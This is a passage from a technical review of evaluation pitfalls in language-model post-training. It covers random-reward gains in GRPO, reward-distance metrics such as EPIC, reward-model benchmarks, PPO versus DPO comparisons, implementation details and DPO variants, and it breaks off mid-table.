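| A chosen incorrect answer | 24.1 | 2.7 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 0 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 | −7.6 |

A paper that proposed majority voting and reported only that result could claim 93% of the benefit of an answer key, even though the random reward gives 74% of it. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random reward or got worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published training methods on ten models and found that they worked consistently on Qwen but often did nothing for the others. The advantage of correct rewards was clearer on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, where the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

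Part of the 21.4-point gain comes from a low starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its answers, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Forcing each answer to begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training, a gain equal to 15 of the 21.4 points.

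Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found another reason for the low starting accuracy. The official chat template, the fixed text wrapped around each question, makes Qwen's base models considerably less accurate. Much of the apparent gain from training restored accuracy the model already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu propose a minimum standard that would catch such cases: a training method presented as improving reasoning should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples.

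### Why would a coin flip help?

The training algorithm in these experiments, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws a group of responses to each problem and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If a coin flip decides each reward, correct and incorrect responses both have an average advantage of zero, so any consistent direction in training must come from something other than the reward.

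Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, a token with probability 0.5 gets no further upward push once its probability reaches 0.6. A token with probability 0.85 would have a limit of 1.02, which it can't reach, so clipping never stops upward pushes on it. Over many random updates, the model would drift toward what it already tended to do. In their tests without clipping, accuracy did not rise reliably, although some seeds improved by chance.

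Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with several runs and found the opposite pattern, with accuracy often improving without clipping and sometimes falling with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. They conclude that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied but does not cause the gains.

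Their own explanation is that strong models have less to lose. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ responses to a problem are correct. Chen and colleagues define the damage from random rewards as the total advantage that correct responses should have received but did not, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 responses, the average damage is 4 if half of them are correct and 0.94 if 15 are. This can explain why training a strong model is more stable. It doesn't explain an improvement, because the average damage equals the total advantage that correct responses would have received from a perfect reward. Random rewards therefore destroy all of the useful signal on average, however strong the model is. The formula is symmetric, so a model with one correct response in 16 loses as little as a model with 15.

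Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer test, both rates were zero. They then generated fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved accuracy, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model.

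There is strong evidence that Qwen had seen the test, but weaker evidence that this caused the gains, since the fresh problems also differed in kind and difficulty. The correct reward on those problems gave partial credit for close answers, while the random reward was still 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues offer a counterexample, a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs, which also improved with random rewards. But they mention that its base model and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so this result doesn't settle whether contamination caused the gains.

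The best evidence against contamination as a full explanation comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, fall 2026). The team used synthetic problems and saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model whose training stages are public. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when training had moved to a curated mix with more task-focused data. The team collected responses from each checkpoint, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same responses and rewards, 16 times for each combination.

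| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so response quality cannot fully explain the gains. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever exceeded 23%. They conclude that random updates can bring out abilities a model has but does not yet use, provided the prompt evokes them.

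The averages matter more than the maxima. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, over 90% of the total for all 16 runs, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average. A researcher who ran this experiment once would most likely have seen almost no gain, but one who ran it several times and reported the best run could have claimed a large improvement.

Researchers have not agreed on a cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that it is memorization and looks for the mechanism inside the network. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic answer checking, considers the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Whatever the cause, a gain on one Qwen model and one old benchmark is weak evidence for a new reward unless the paper also reports results for a random reward in the same setup.

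Matching the starting accuracy of two models isn't enough either. Two of Mao's checkpoints each solved 3.5% of the problems before training. With the same correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A policy's score depends on much besides the quality of the reward, so it would be useful to evaluate the reward directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) describes two ways a policy's score can mislead. A good reward can get a low score because the reinforcement learning algorithm cannot optimize it, and a bad reward can get a high score because it happens to work in the test environment. For example, suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy goes to A and gets a perfect score, but if A later becomes unreachable,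 it goes to C, the user's last choice.

Comparing two reward functions number by number doesn't work, because very different numbers can produce the same behavior. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding a shaping term like AIRL's, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for any function $\Phi$ of the state. The distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), removes these differences before it compares anything. It first converts each reward $R$ to a standard form:

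$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Any shaping term drops out. A constant $c$ does too, because it contributes $c + \gamma c - c - \gamma c = 0$. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardized rewards over a broad sample of transitions and converts it to a distance:

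$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for exact opposites. Computing it does not require training a policy, so the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm cannot affect it. Gleave and colleagues also report that the distance predicted how well policies trained on the learned rewards would do.

They prove a guarantee as well. If $\pi_B$ is the best policy for the learned reward $R_B$, the return it gives up under the true reward $R_A$ is at most

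$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where $K$ measures how poorly the sample of transitions covers what the best policies do. The bound goes to zero with the distance, but it is very loose. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a uniform sample guarantees only that $K$ is at most 400. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of the distance is then 640,000 times the size of the reward.

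*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound, which roughly means that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to what the policy could have gained. In an invented example, a coin flip picks which of two states comes next, whatever the policy does. Under both the true and learned rewards, landing in one state gives 100 and landing in the other gives −100. Pressing the left button instead of the right adds 1 under the true reward and subtracts 1 under the learned reward. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.99995 and an EPIC distance of 0.005 because they agree on the large values. But the policy controls only which button is pressed, and the learned reward always favors the wrong one.

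EPIC also ignores constants added to the reward, which is safe only if rewards continue forever, as the theory assumes. If episodes can end early, subtracting 3 from every step can turn a reward for staying upright into a reward for falling, yet the EPIC distance between the two is still zero. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), computing the exact standard form requires access to every transition, so all but small environments need approximations. EPIC also needs the true reward for comparison, which is rarely available outside a benchmark.

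### Training a new policy on a frozen reward

A simpler test is to freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. In most robot-control experiments, the reward and the policy are trained together, and the published score measures that policy. It may have learned good behavior from a series of temporary rewards, none of which would work alone. An ideal GAIL discriminator is an extreme case. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything they do, so a frozen copy would reward all of that behavior equally.

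McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran this test for preference learning on HalfCheetah. They generated the preferences from the true reward and kept the number of comparisons fixed, but varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

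Longer training gave better original policies, but new policies trained on the resulting rewards did worse. The usual comparison, which scores the original policies, would have favored the setting with the least reusable reward.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons were the cause, because a policy that trains for longer between rounds soon produces mostly good clips, leaving the reward model with few examples of bad behavior or of the steps that lead from bad to good. A new policy starts out bad, so it has to learn from the part of the reward that those examples would have trained. This effect did not appear in their small grid-like environments. In one of them, a reward ensemble left the original policy's performance unchanged but stopped new policies from failing, so the usual evaluation would have shown no benefit from the ensemble.

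The evidence comes from simple tasks. The test also requires more training runs, and its results still depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Whether it is the right test depends on what the paper claims. Someone who only needs a robot that works in the training environment can keep the original policy and discard the reward. But if a paper claims to have learned what people want, its learned reward should also work when used to train a new policy.

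### Does reward-model accuracy predict the trained policy?

Language model developers usually freeze the reward model before they train the policy, so their normal process includes a retraining test. This test takes a lot of compute, and most papers on reward models instead report accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the better response higher.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some mistakes affect training much more than others. Suppose two reward models each rank 90 of 100 comparisons correctly. The first makes its mistakes on pairs of mediocre responses, which hardly matters because the policy will move away from both. The second gives its highest scores to long, confident and false answers, so a policy trained on it will learn to produce them. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a mild form of this when reward models with nearly the same accuracy often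 gave their top score to different summaries from the same set of 16.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. They used a synthetic setup in which another reward model replaced the human judge. Accuracy and policy quality were only weakly correlated, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. How well accuracy predicted policy quality also depended on how they measured accuracy. A synthetic judge makes such an experiment affordable, but it cannot show whether people would notice the differences between policies.

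Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained copies of one Llama model with different reward models for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, and let visitors to a public chatbot comparison site vote on the results. They then checked which of 12 measures of a reward model, computed without any training, best predicted the votes. Plain accuracy on human preferences was among the better predictors. This is more encouraging than the synthetic result, but it rests on a small number of reward models and on policies trained with DPO on pairs that the reward models had labeled. A policy trained against the reward model with PPO has many more chances to exploit its errors.

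In most questions in *RewardBench 2* (2025), by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench, which used pairs. But the expected score from guessing also falls, from 50% to 25%, so the drop alone doesn't show that the new questions are harder. Scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with results in best-of-n sampling.

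With PPO, the benchmark predicted policy quality less reliably. A high-ranked reward model built on a different base model from the policy's could train a worse policy than a lower-ranked reward model built on the same one. One plausible reason is that a reward model is most accurate on text similar to what its own base model would write, and PPO keeps moving the policy toward text that the reward model scores incorrectly.

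Sharing a base model with the policy is therefore a confounder that leaderboard scores don't capture. If a team builds its new reward model on the same base model as its policy and downloads baselines built on other base models, the new reward model can win because it matches the policy better. Training both reward-learning methods on the same base model would remove that advantage, but the result might still hold only for policies from the same model family.

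## Does reinforcement learning on a learned reward beat direct preference optimization?

In practice, switching between PPO and DPO changes the objective, the text the policy trains on, the amount of computation training takes and the number of settings to tune. Papers often present the comparison as one between objectives alone, because both methods can learn from the same preference pairs.

### Two pipelines

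PPO and DPO both usually start from an SFT model, which has had supervised fine-tuning on example answers. With PPO, the policy then keeps generating new responses, which a separate reward model scores. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, note that PPO training typically keeps three or four models in memory. They list 14 settings for PPO and four for the reward model, against five for DPO. The extra settings create more ways to run a weak PPO baseline, and they also give researchers who favor PPO more room to improve it.

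Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, often generated by other models. If the policy develops a flaw that appears in none of these responses, the preference pairs contain nothing to correct it. PPO scores the policy's current outputs, so it can correct the flaw if the reward model penalizes it.

Iterative or online DPO, a third option, separates some of these differences. It generates new responses during training, has a reward model or another judge label them, and applies the DPO loss to the new pairs.

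| Method | Text it trains on | Who judges new text? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed pairs | Nobody |
| Iterative or online DPO | New responses from the policy | Usually a reward model |
| PPO | New responses from the policy | A reward model |

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that a DPO variant with online exploration beat ordinary DPO, according to both a separate reward model and GPT-4. A comparison of PPO with ordinary DPO may therefore be measuring the value of fresh data.

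### Did earlier papers run PPO badly?

By early 2024, DPO had produced many of the best results on academic benchmarks, while the best-known chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, came from PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, blamed weak PPO implementations. They identified three details that mattered:

- Advantage normalization rescales the advantages, which measure how much better an action did than expected, to mean zero and a standard deviation of one.
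- A large batch, 512 responses instead of 64, makes each update less noisy.
- A moving-average reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty doesn't keep pulling the policy back to where it started.

They added the details one at a time on a dialogue task and on APPS, a set of programming problems. A separate reward model scored the dialogue. The APPS figures are the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved.

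| Version | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 3.7% |
| PPO with none of the three | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

On introductory programming problems, the plain version of PPO trails iterative DPO by 16 points, while the full version leads it by 10. Adding advantage normalization alone reverses the ranking. Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern in robot control, where unadvertised implementation details mattered more than the update rule.

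On dialogue, PPO beat iterative DPO even with none of the three details, and ordinary DPO scored only 0.611. Adding all three details raised PPO's score by 0.012. If earlier papers found DPO ahead on dialogue, omitting these details is unlikely to be the main reason.

Xu and colleagues identify the large batch as the most beneficial change. In their own ablation, however, advantage normalization gives the largest gain, or ties for it, on every measure they report. They added normalization first, though, and a large batch might have helped more if they had started with that instead.

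The code results also have limited bearing on reward learning, because they used a fixed rule instead of a learned reward. A program earned 10 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. PPO's advantage depends on model size. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even the full version of PPO solved slightly fewer introductory problems than the SFT model, 29.4% against 30.0%.

On CodeContest, a harder programming benchmark, PPO solved 22.4% of problems and ordinary DPO solved none, although DPO started from an SFT model that solved 15.2%. After one epoch, the DPO model was writing meaningless snippets. This drop looks more like a failed training run than a measurement of what DPO can do. The team tried several batch sizes for DPO but reports only one learning rate, $10^{-6}$.

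### How much of the dialogue lead comes from fresh data?

We can roughly split PPO's 0.107 lead over ordinary DPO in the dialogue scores into two parts. Moving from ordinary to iterative DPO, which adds new responses and a reward model to label them, accounts for 0.067. The remaining 0.040 is the gap between iterative DPO and PPO, which includes the effects of every other difference between the two programs.

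PPO's remaining advantage could be due to chance. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, PPO won 36, iterative DPO won 28 and the rest were ties. If the 64 decided comparisons were coin flips, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a third of the time. PPO beat ordinary DPO 42 to 30, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Human raters also favored PPO, by 45 to 29 over ordinary DPO and 38 to 33 over iterative DPO.

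PPO's lead also depends on the KL weight $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, PPO leads ordinary DPO by 0.107, but at $\beta = 0.2$, PPO's score drops to 0.629 and its lead shrinks to 0.032. Using the same $\beta$ for both methods doesn't make the comparison neutral, because PPO's effective penalty depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

### What the DPO loss leaves open

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for DPO to go wrong. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference model writes the first two half the time each and never writes the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

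$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. So a policy that writes the preferred response 10% of the time and the third response 90% of the time has the same loss as one that always writes the preferred response. PPO's objective rules out the first policy because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never writes.

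Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty is never infinite. The example shows only what the loss permits, and training may not produce it. But in a small experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

Huang and colleagues saw a related effect at full scale, where the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected responses generally fell during DPO training. Since the implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model, even the preferred responses were becoming less likely, and the lost probability must have gone to responses outside the pairs. That isn't necessarily harmful, but the DPO loss contains no term that measures the quality of those other responses.

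### The same filter can help one method and hurt the other

Some of the most striking numbers in Xu's paper concern SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels responses for safety as well as helpfulness. The team removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and then also those in which both were safe. Higher is better in every column:

| Training pairs | PPO, helpfulness | DPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe responses | DPO, safe responses |
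|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69 | −1.62 | 99.5% | 71.8% |
| Without unsafe–unsafe pairs | 5.88 | 2.46 | 92.6% | 80.8% |
| Also without safe–safe pairs | −8.04 | −2.86 | 94.9% | 95.8% |

PPO easily beats DPO on the full data. On the most heavily filtered data, DPO wins on both measures because the remaining pairs train the reward model only on safety, and PPO's policy learns that refusing to answer is always safe. The paper's main results compare PPO trained on all pairs with DPO trained on the most filtered ones. This gives DPO its best safety rate but leaves out a version of DPO that was more helpful than the PPO model in the same table.

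The starting model is another confounder. In the first row, DPO started from a model with extra fine-tuning on safe responses, but PPO did not. Without that fine-tuning, DPO's safety rate was 55.4%. The fine-tuning barely changed PPO's safety rate, which supports the team's view that DPO is more sensitive to a mismatch between the starting model and the preference data.

The developers of Tulu, a series of open language models, tried to separate these influences by starting from one SFT model and varying the preference data, algorithm, reward model and training prompts in turn. Across 14 preference datasets, they found that the quality of the judgments mattered more than the quality of the responses being judged. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi et al., 2025) reports that PPO slightly outperformed DPO on several benchmarks in the Tulu work, and that larger reward models and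 synthetic data annotated for helpfulness brought further gains. It adds that the Tulu work explored few hyperparameters and few other algorithms.

### Three details in a summarization program

Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on TL;DR, the Reddit summarization task. They trained Pythia models of three sizes with four seeds each and documented more than 20 implementation details. Their largest PPO model beat the human-written reference summaries nearly 80% of the time, with GPT-3.5 as judge. Three of the details take only a few lines of code but can change such a result.

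A special token marks the end of a summary, and a padding token fills the unused positions in a batch. Many programs use the same token for both. Their training code ignores padding, so it also ignores the end marker, and the model never learns to stop.

The reward model makes this worse because it learns to give a meaningful score only at the end marker. In one example, the score there was 0.65, while most other tokens scored between about −7 and −2. A program that reads the score at the wrong position therefore trains the policy on meaningless scores. The original program apparently gave any summary without an end marker a fixed score of −1, and the reproduction does the same.

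Giving every unfinished summary a fixed score of −1 penalizes it only if a finished summary would have scored higher. Huang's team prints two summaries from a small SFT model that a large reward model scored at −3.4 and −4.0. A policy that writes such summaries would get a higher reward by not finishing them. The same problem arises in robot control with the value assigned to the time after an episode ends.

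**Reward whitening.** This optional step divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation $s$ while preserving their mean $m$:

$$r' = \frac{r - m}{s} + m$$

With whitening, the summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, those produced with and without whitening did about equally well. A reader who ignored length would conclude that whitening makes summaries worse, when most of the effect comes from length.

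Huang's team doesn't explain the shortening, but termination bias is a plausible cause. Ignoring the KL penalty, if a 50-token summary receives a reward of 4.5 at the last token and nothing before it, the mean is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.63. After whitening, the last token receives 7.09 and each earlier token receives −0.053, so every additional token is now penalized. With a negative mean reward, the same formula could favor longer summaries.

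Dropout distorts PPO's probability ratios, which should all be exactly 1 at the start of an update. With dropout on, two passes through the same network switch off different units and give different probabilities, so the ratios and the KL penalty are wrong before any learning has happened. The team switched dropout off everywhere. By comparison, padding on the left instead of the right changed the largest reward model's average score by only about 0.0005, which they consider negligible.

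The same study compared DPO's implicit reward with an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs, in the same order and with the same learning rate. DPO's validation accuracy was lower at all three model sizes. This is some evidence for keeping a separate reward model, though the shared learning rate may suit one loss better than the other.

### Two divisions in GRPO

Since 2025, much of the argument has moved from PPO to GRPO, which saves computation by dropping PPO's value network, the part that predicts future reward. Its advantage $A_i$ already contains one division, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The full objective adds a second. Leaving out clipping, the weight on each token of response $i$ is

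$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the response's length in tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that both divisions are mistakes, and they remove them in a version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right").

The division by length is easier to judge. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training discourages the long answer less per token, so wrong answers tend to grow. Among correct answers, it favors the short ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this bias may partly explain why the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, kept getting longer during training, which many readers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning.

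They also found the same division in every popular open-source PPO implementation for language models that they checked, although PPO's published objective doesn't include it. The division predates GRPO. "PPO" results obtained with one of these implementations may therefore come from a different objective than the one printed in the paper.

The division by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. With eight answers per question and a reward of 1 for a correct one, the advantages are:

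| Correct answers | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Total size, divided | Total size, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 | 1.75 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 | 4.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 | 1.75 |

The total is the sum of the absolute values of all eight advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation raises a lopsided question's weight from 44% to 66% of an evenly split one's, so the evenly split question still has more weight overall. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes GRPO as putting heavy emphasis on nearly decided questions and very little on evenly split ones. That description fits the rarer answer in a lopsided group, whose advantage is 2.65, but not the question's total weight.

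Whether dividing by the standard deviation counts as a bias depends on the goal. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), earlier work showed that, apart from clipping, GRPO with large groups maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5%. Dropping the division suits someone who wants the highest average accuracy, while someone who cares more about progress on very hard questions might keep it. Another bias remains even without the division. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) traces it to learning only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

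Deleting the two terms also changes the scale of the loss, which makes the two versions harder to compare. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that removing the standard deviation can shrink the advantages nearly threefold for groups of eight, while removing the length can enlarge the loss by a factor of about 1,000 to 30,000. Common optimizers cancel much of a constant change in scale, but the change still alters the weight of any KL penalty relative to the rest of the loss. A fair test therefore requires retuning that penalty, and probably the learning rate.

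Different names can also make similar methods look distinct. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the resulting advantages equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the group size, or 8/7 for a group of eight. If a paper reports a large difference between the two methods, the cause must be that constant or something else in the code.

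### One model, two sets of probabilities

Reinforcement learning systems for language models usually use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute the updates. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. If the probabilities differed by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, the two probabilities for a 2,000-token response would differ by a factor of 7.4. Random differences would partly cancel, but the updates would still train the policy on text from a slightly different policy.

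Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace the problem to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. BF16 covers a wide range of values but represents them coarsely. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078, compared with about 1.0010 in the older FP16 format.

The test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. With BF16, the Dr. GRPO version of GRPO peaked at 73% in the VeRL framework and 84% in the Oat framework, then collapsed. A correction that reweights each token by the ratio of the two probabilities raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but those runs also collapsed.

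Changing the framework therefore improved GRPO by 11 points, more than the correction did in either framework. If one team ran plain GRPO in Oat and another ran the corrected version in VeRL, plain GRPO would score higher, 84% to 82%. Qi and colleagues also had to fix a bug in VeRL's Dr. GRPO before they could start.

When both generation and training used FP16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared, and accuracy approached 100%. Several corrections that looked like algorithmic improvements had mainly been compensating for rounding. The main test measures training accuracy on a small, selected set of problems, but FP16 also helped with larger models, another model family and other training methods. The team cautions that FP16's limited range could cause problems in extremely large models.

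These experiments used rewards that a program can check, but the mismatch doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so it should also affect PPO or GRPO with a learned reward. Ordinary DPO avoids the problem because it generates no text during training. A comparison run in BF16 could therefore make DPO look better than reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to either objective.

### Seventeen algorithms on one model

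The largest comparison so far is the one by Spangher and colleagues, who ran more than 3,500 training runs on 17 algorithms. All of them trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, on TL;DR summaries and on a dataset of helpful and harmless responses. A 7-billion-parameter model then judged how often each result beat the SFT model on 200 prompts. These are some of the win rates:

| Method | TL;DR | Helpful and harmless |
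|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, online | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| DQN | 35% | 42% |

REINFORCE is the simplest way to make high-reward responses more likely, and DQN (deep Q-networks) is an older method from work on video games. DPO beats PPO by about 10 points on both tasks, the opposite of Xu's result. But two other reinforcement learning methods do about as well as DPO or better, so PPO's low score is not evidence against reinforcement learning on a learned reward. Scores for the reinforcement learning methods range from 35% to 75% on TL;DR, a much wider spread than the gap between the best of them and DPO.

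In this study, DPO also used new preferences collected throughout training. The result therefore doesn't support DPO with fixed pairs and no generation, which is the version most people have in mind when they choose DPO to save computation.

The tuning may have put PPO at a disadvantage. Each algorithm got a grid over three settings with three values each. For PPO, these were the learning rate, the KL weight and the sampling temperature. The search did not vary batch size, advantage normalization or the use of a moving-average reference model, which had made a large difference to PPO on code. The best learning rate was the lowest in the stated grid on every task for DPO and GRPO, and on two of the three tasks for PPO, so even lower rates might have worked better in those cases.

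The judge adds uncertainty because, according to the team, it was right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a model that always beat the SFT model would show a win rate of about 70%. GRPO's 75% therefore reflects either luck, which could explain the difference with only 200 prompts, or a systematic bias in the judge toward some feature of GRPO's summaries. The study also used only one size of trained model, and *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that rankings reversed between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

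In these comparisons, the evidence for using fresh, labeled responses instead of fixed pairs is stronger than the evidence for either loss. Xu's dialogue scores and the 2023 work on iterative learning both favor fresh responses. When DPO also gets fresh responses, PPO does somewhat better than DPO in Xu's dialogue experiment and much worse in Spangher's. Details that neither method's name specifies have large enough effects to produce either result. A cleaner test would give both losses the same newly generated responses, reward model, number format and computing budget, and would tune each until its best settings were no longer at the edge of the search range.

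## Do newer variants of direct preference optimization improve on the original?

The DPO loss takes only a few lines of code, so creating a variant mostly means changing those lines. Researchers have published dozens of variants since 2023, usually with a table in which the new one beats DPO. When two large comparisons from 2026 ran many of these variants in a common pipeline, most of the reported gains disappeared. Their results differ sharply for SimPO, one of the best-known variants, probably in part because only one of the comparisons tuned each method separately.

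### What the variants change

Let $h_c$ and $h_r$ be DPO's log-ratios of policy to reference model for the chosen and the rejected response. Several variants drop the reference model and start instead from the average log-probability per token,

$$\ell = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Two of them convert this average into log-odds, $o = \log p - \log(1-p)$ with $p = e^{\ell}$.

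| Method | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(h_c - h_r)\big)$ |
| IPO | $\big(h_c - h_r - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_c - \ell_r) - \gamma\big)$ |
| ORPO | $-\ell_c - \lambda\log\sigma(o_c - o_r)$ |
| ASFT | $-\ell_c - \lambda\big(\log\sigma(o_c) + \log\sigma(-o_r)\big)$ |

The DPO loss keeps falling however large the gap between the chosen and rejected responses becomes. IPO (identity preference optimization) sets a target for that gap, 5 at $\beta = 0.1$, and penalizes overshooting it. SimPO (simple preference optimization) needs no reference model, which saves memory, and its loss includes a target margin $\gamma$ between the chosen and rejected responses. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) combine SFT and preference training in a single stage. Their losses have no $\beta$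 and add a preference term, weighted by $\lambda$, to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response.

SimPO, ORPO and ASFT also treat length differently from DPO. Raising the log-probability of every token by 0.01 adds 2 to $h$ for a 200-token response and 1 for a 100-token response, but it adds 0.01 to $\ell$ for both. The same $\beta$ therefore has a very different effect in DPO and SimPO.

DPO, IPO, SimPO and the preference part of ORPO are pairwise because they depend only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. ASFT is pointwise because it has one term that raises the chosen response's score and another that lowers the rejected one's.

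### Eight losses in one pipeline

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared these five methods and three more pointwise ones, using about 651 GPU-days. They began with ORPO and ASFT, whose single-stage design makes them hard to compare with DPO. The scores below are Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against those of a fixed baseline model. Length control adjusts for differences in response length.

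| Starting model | Loss | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
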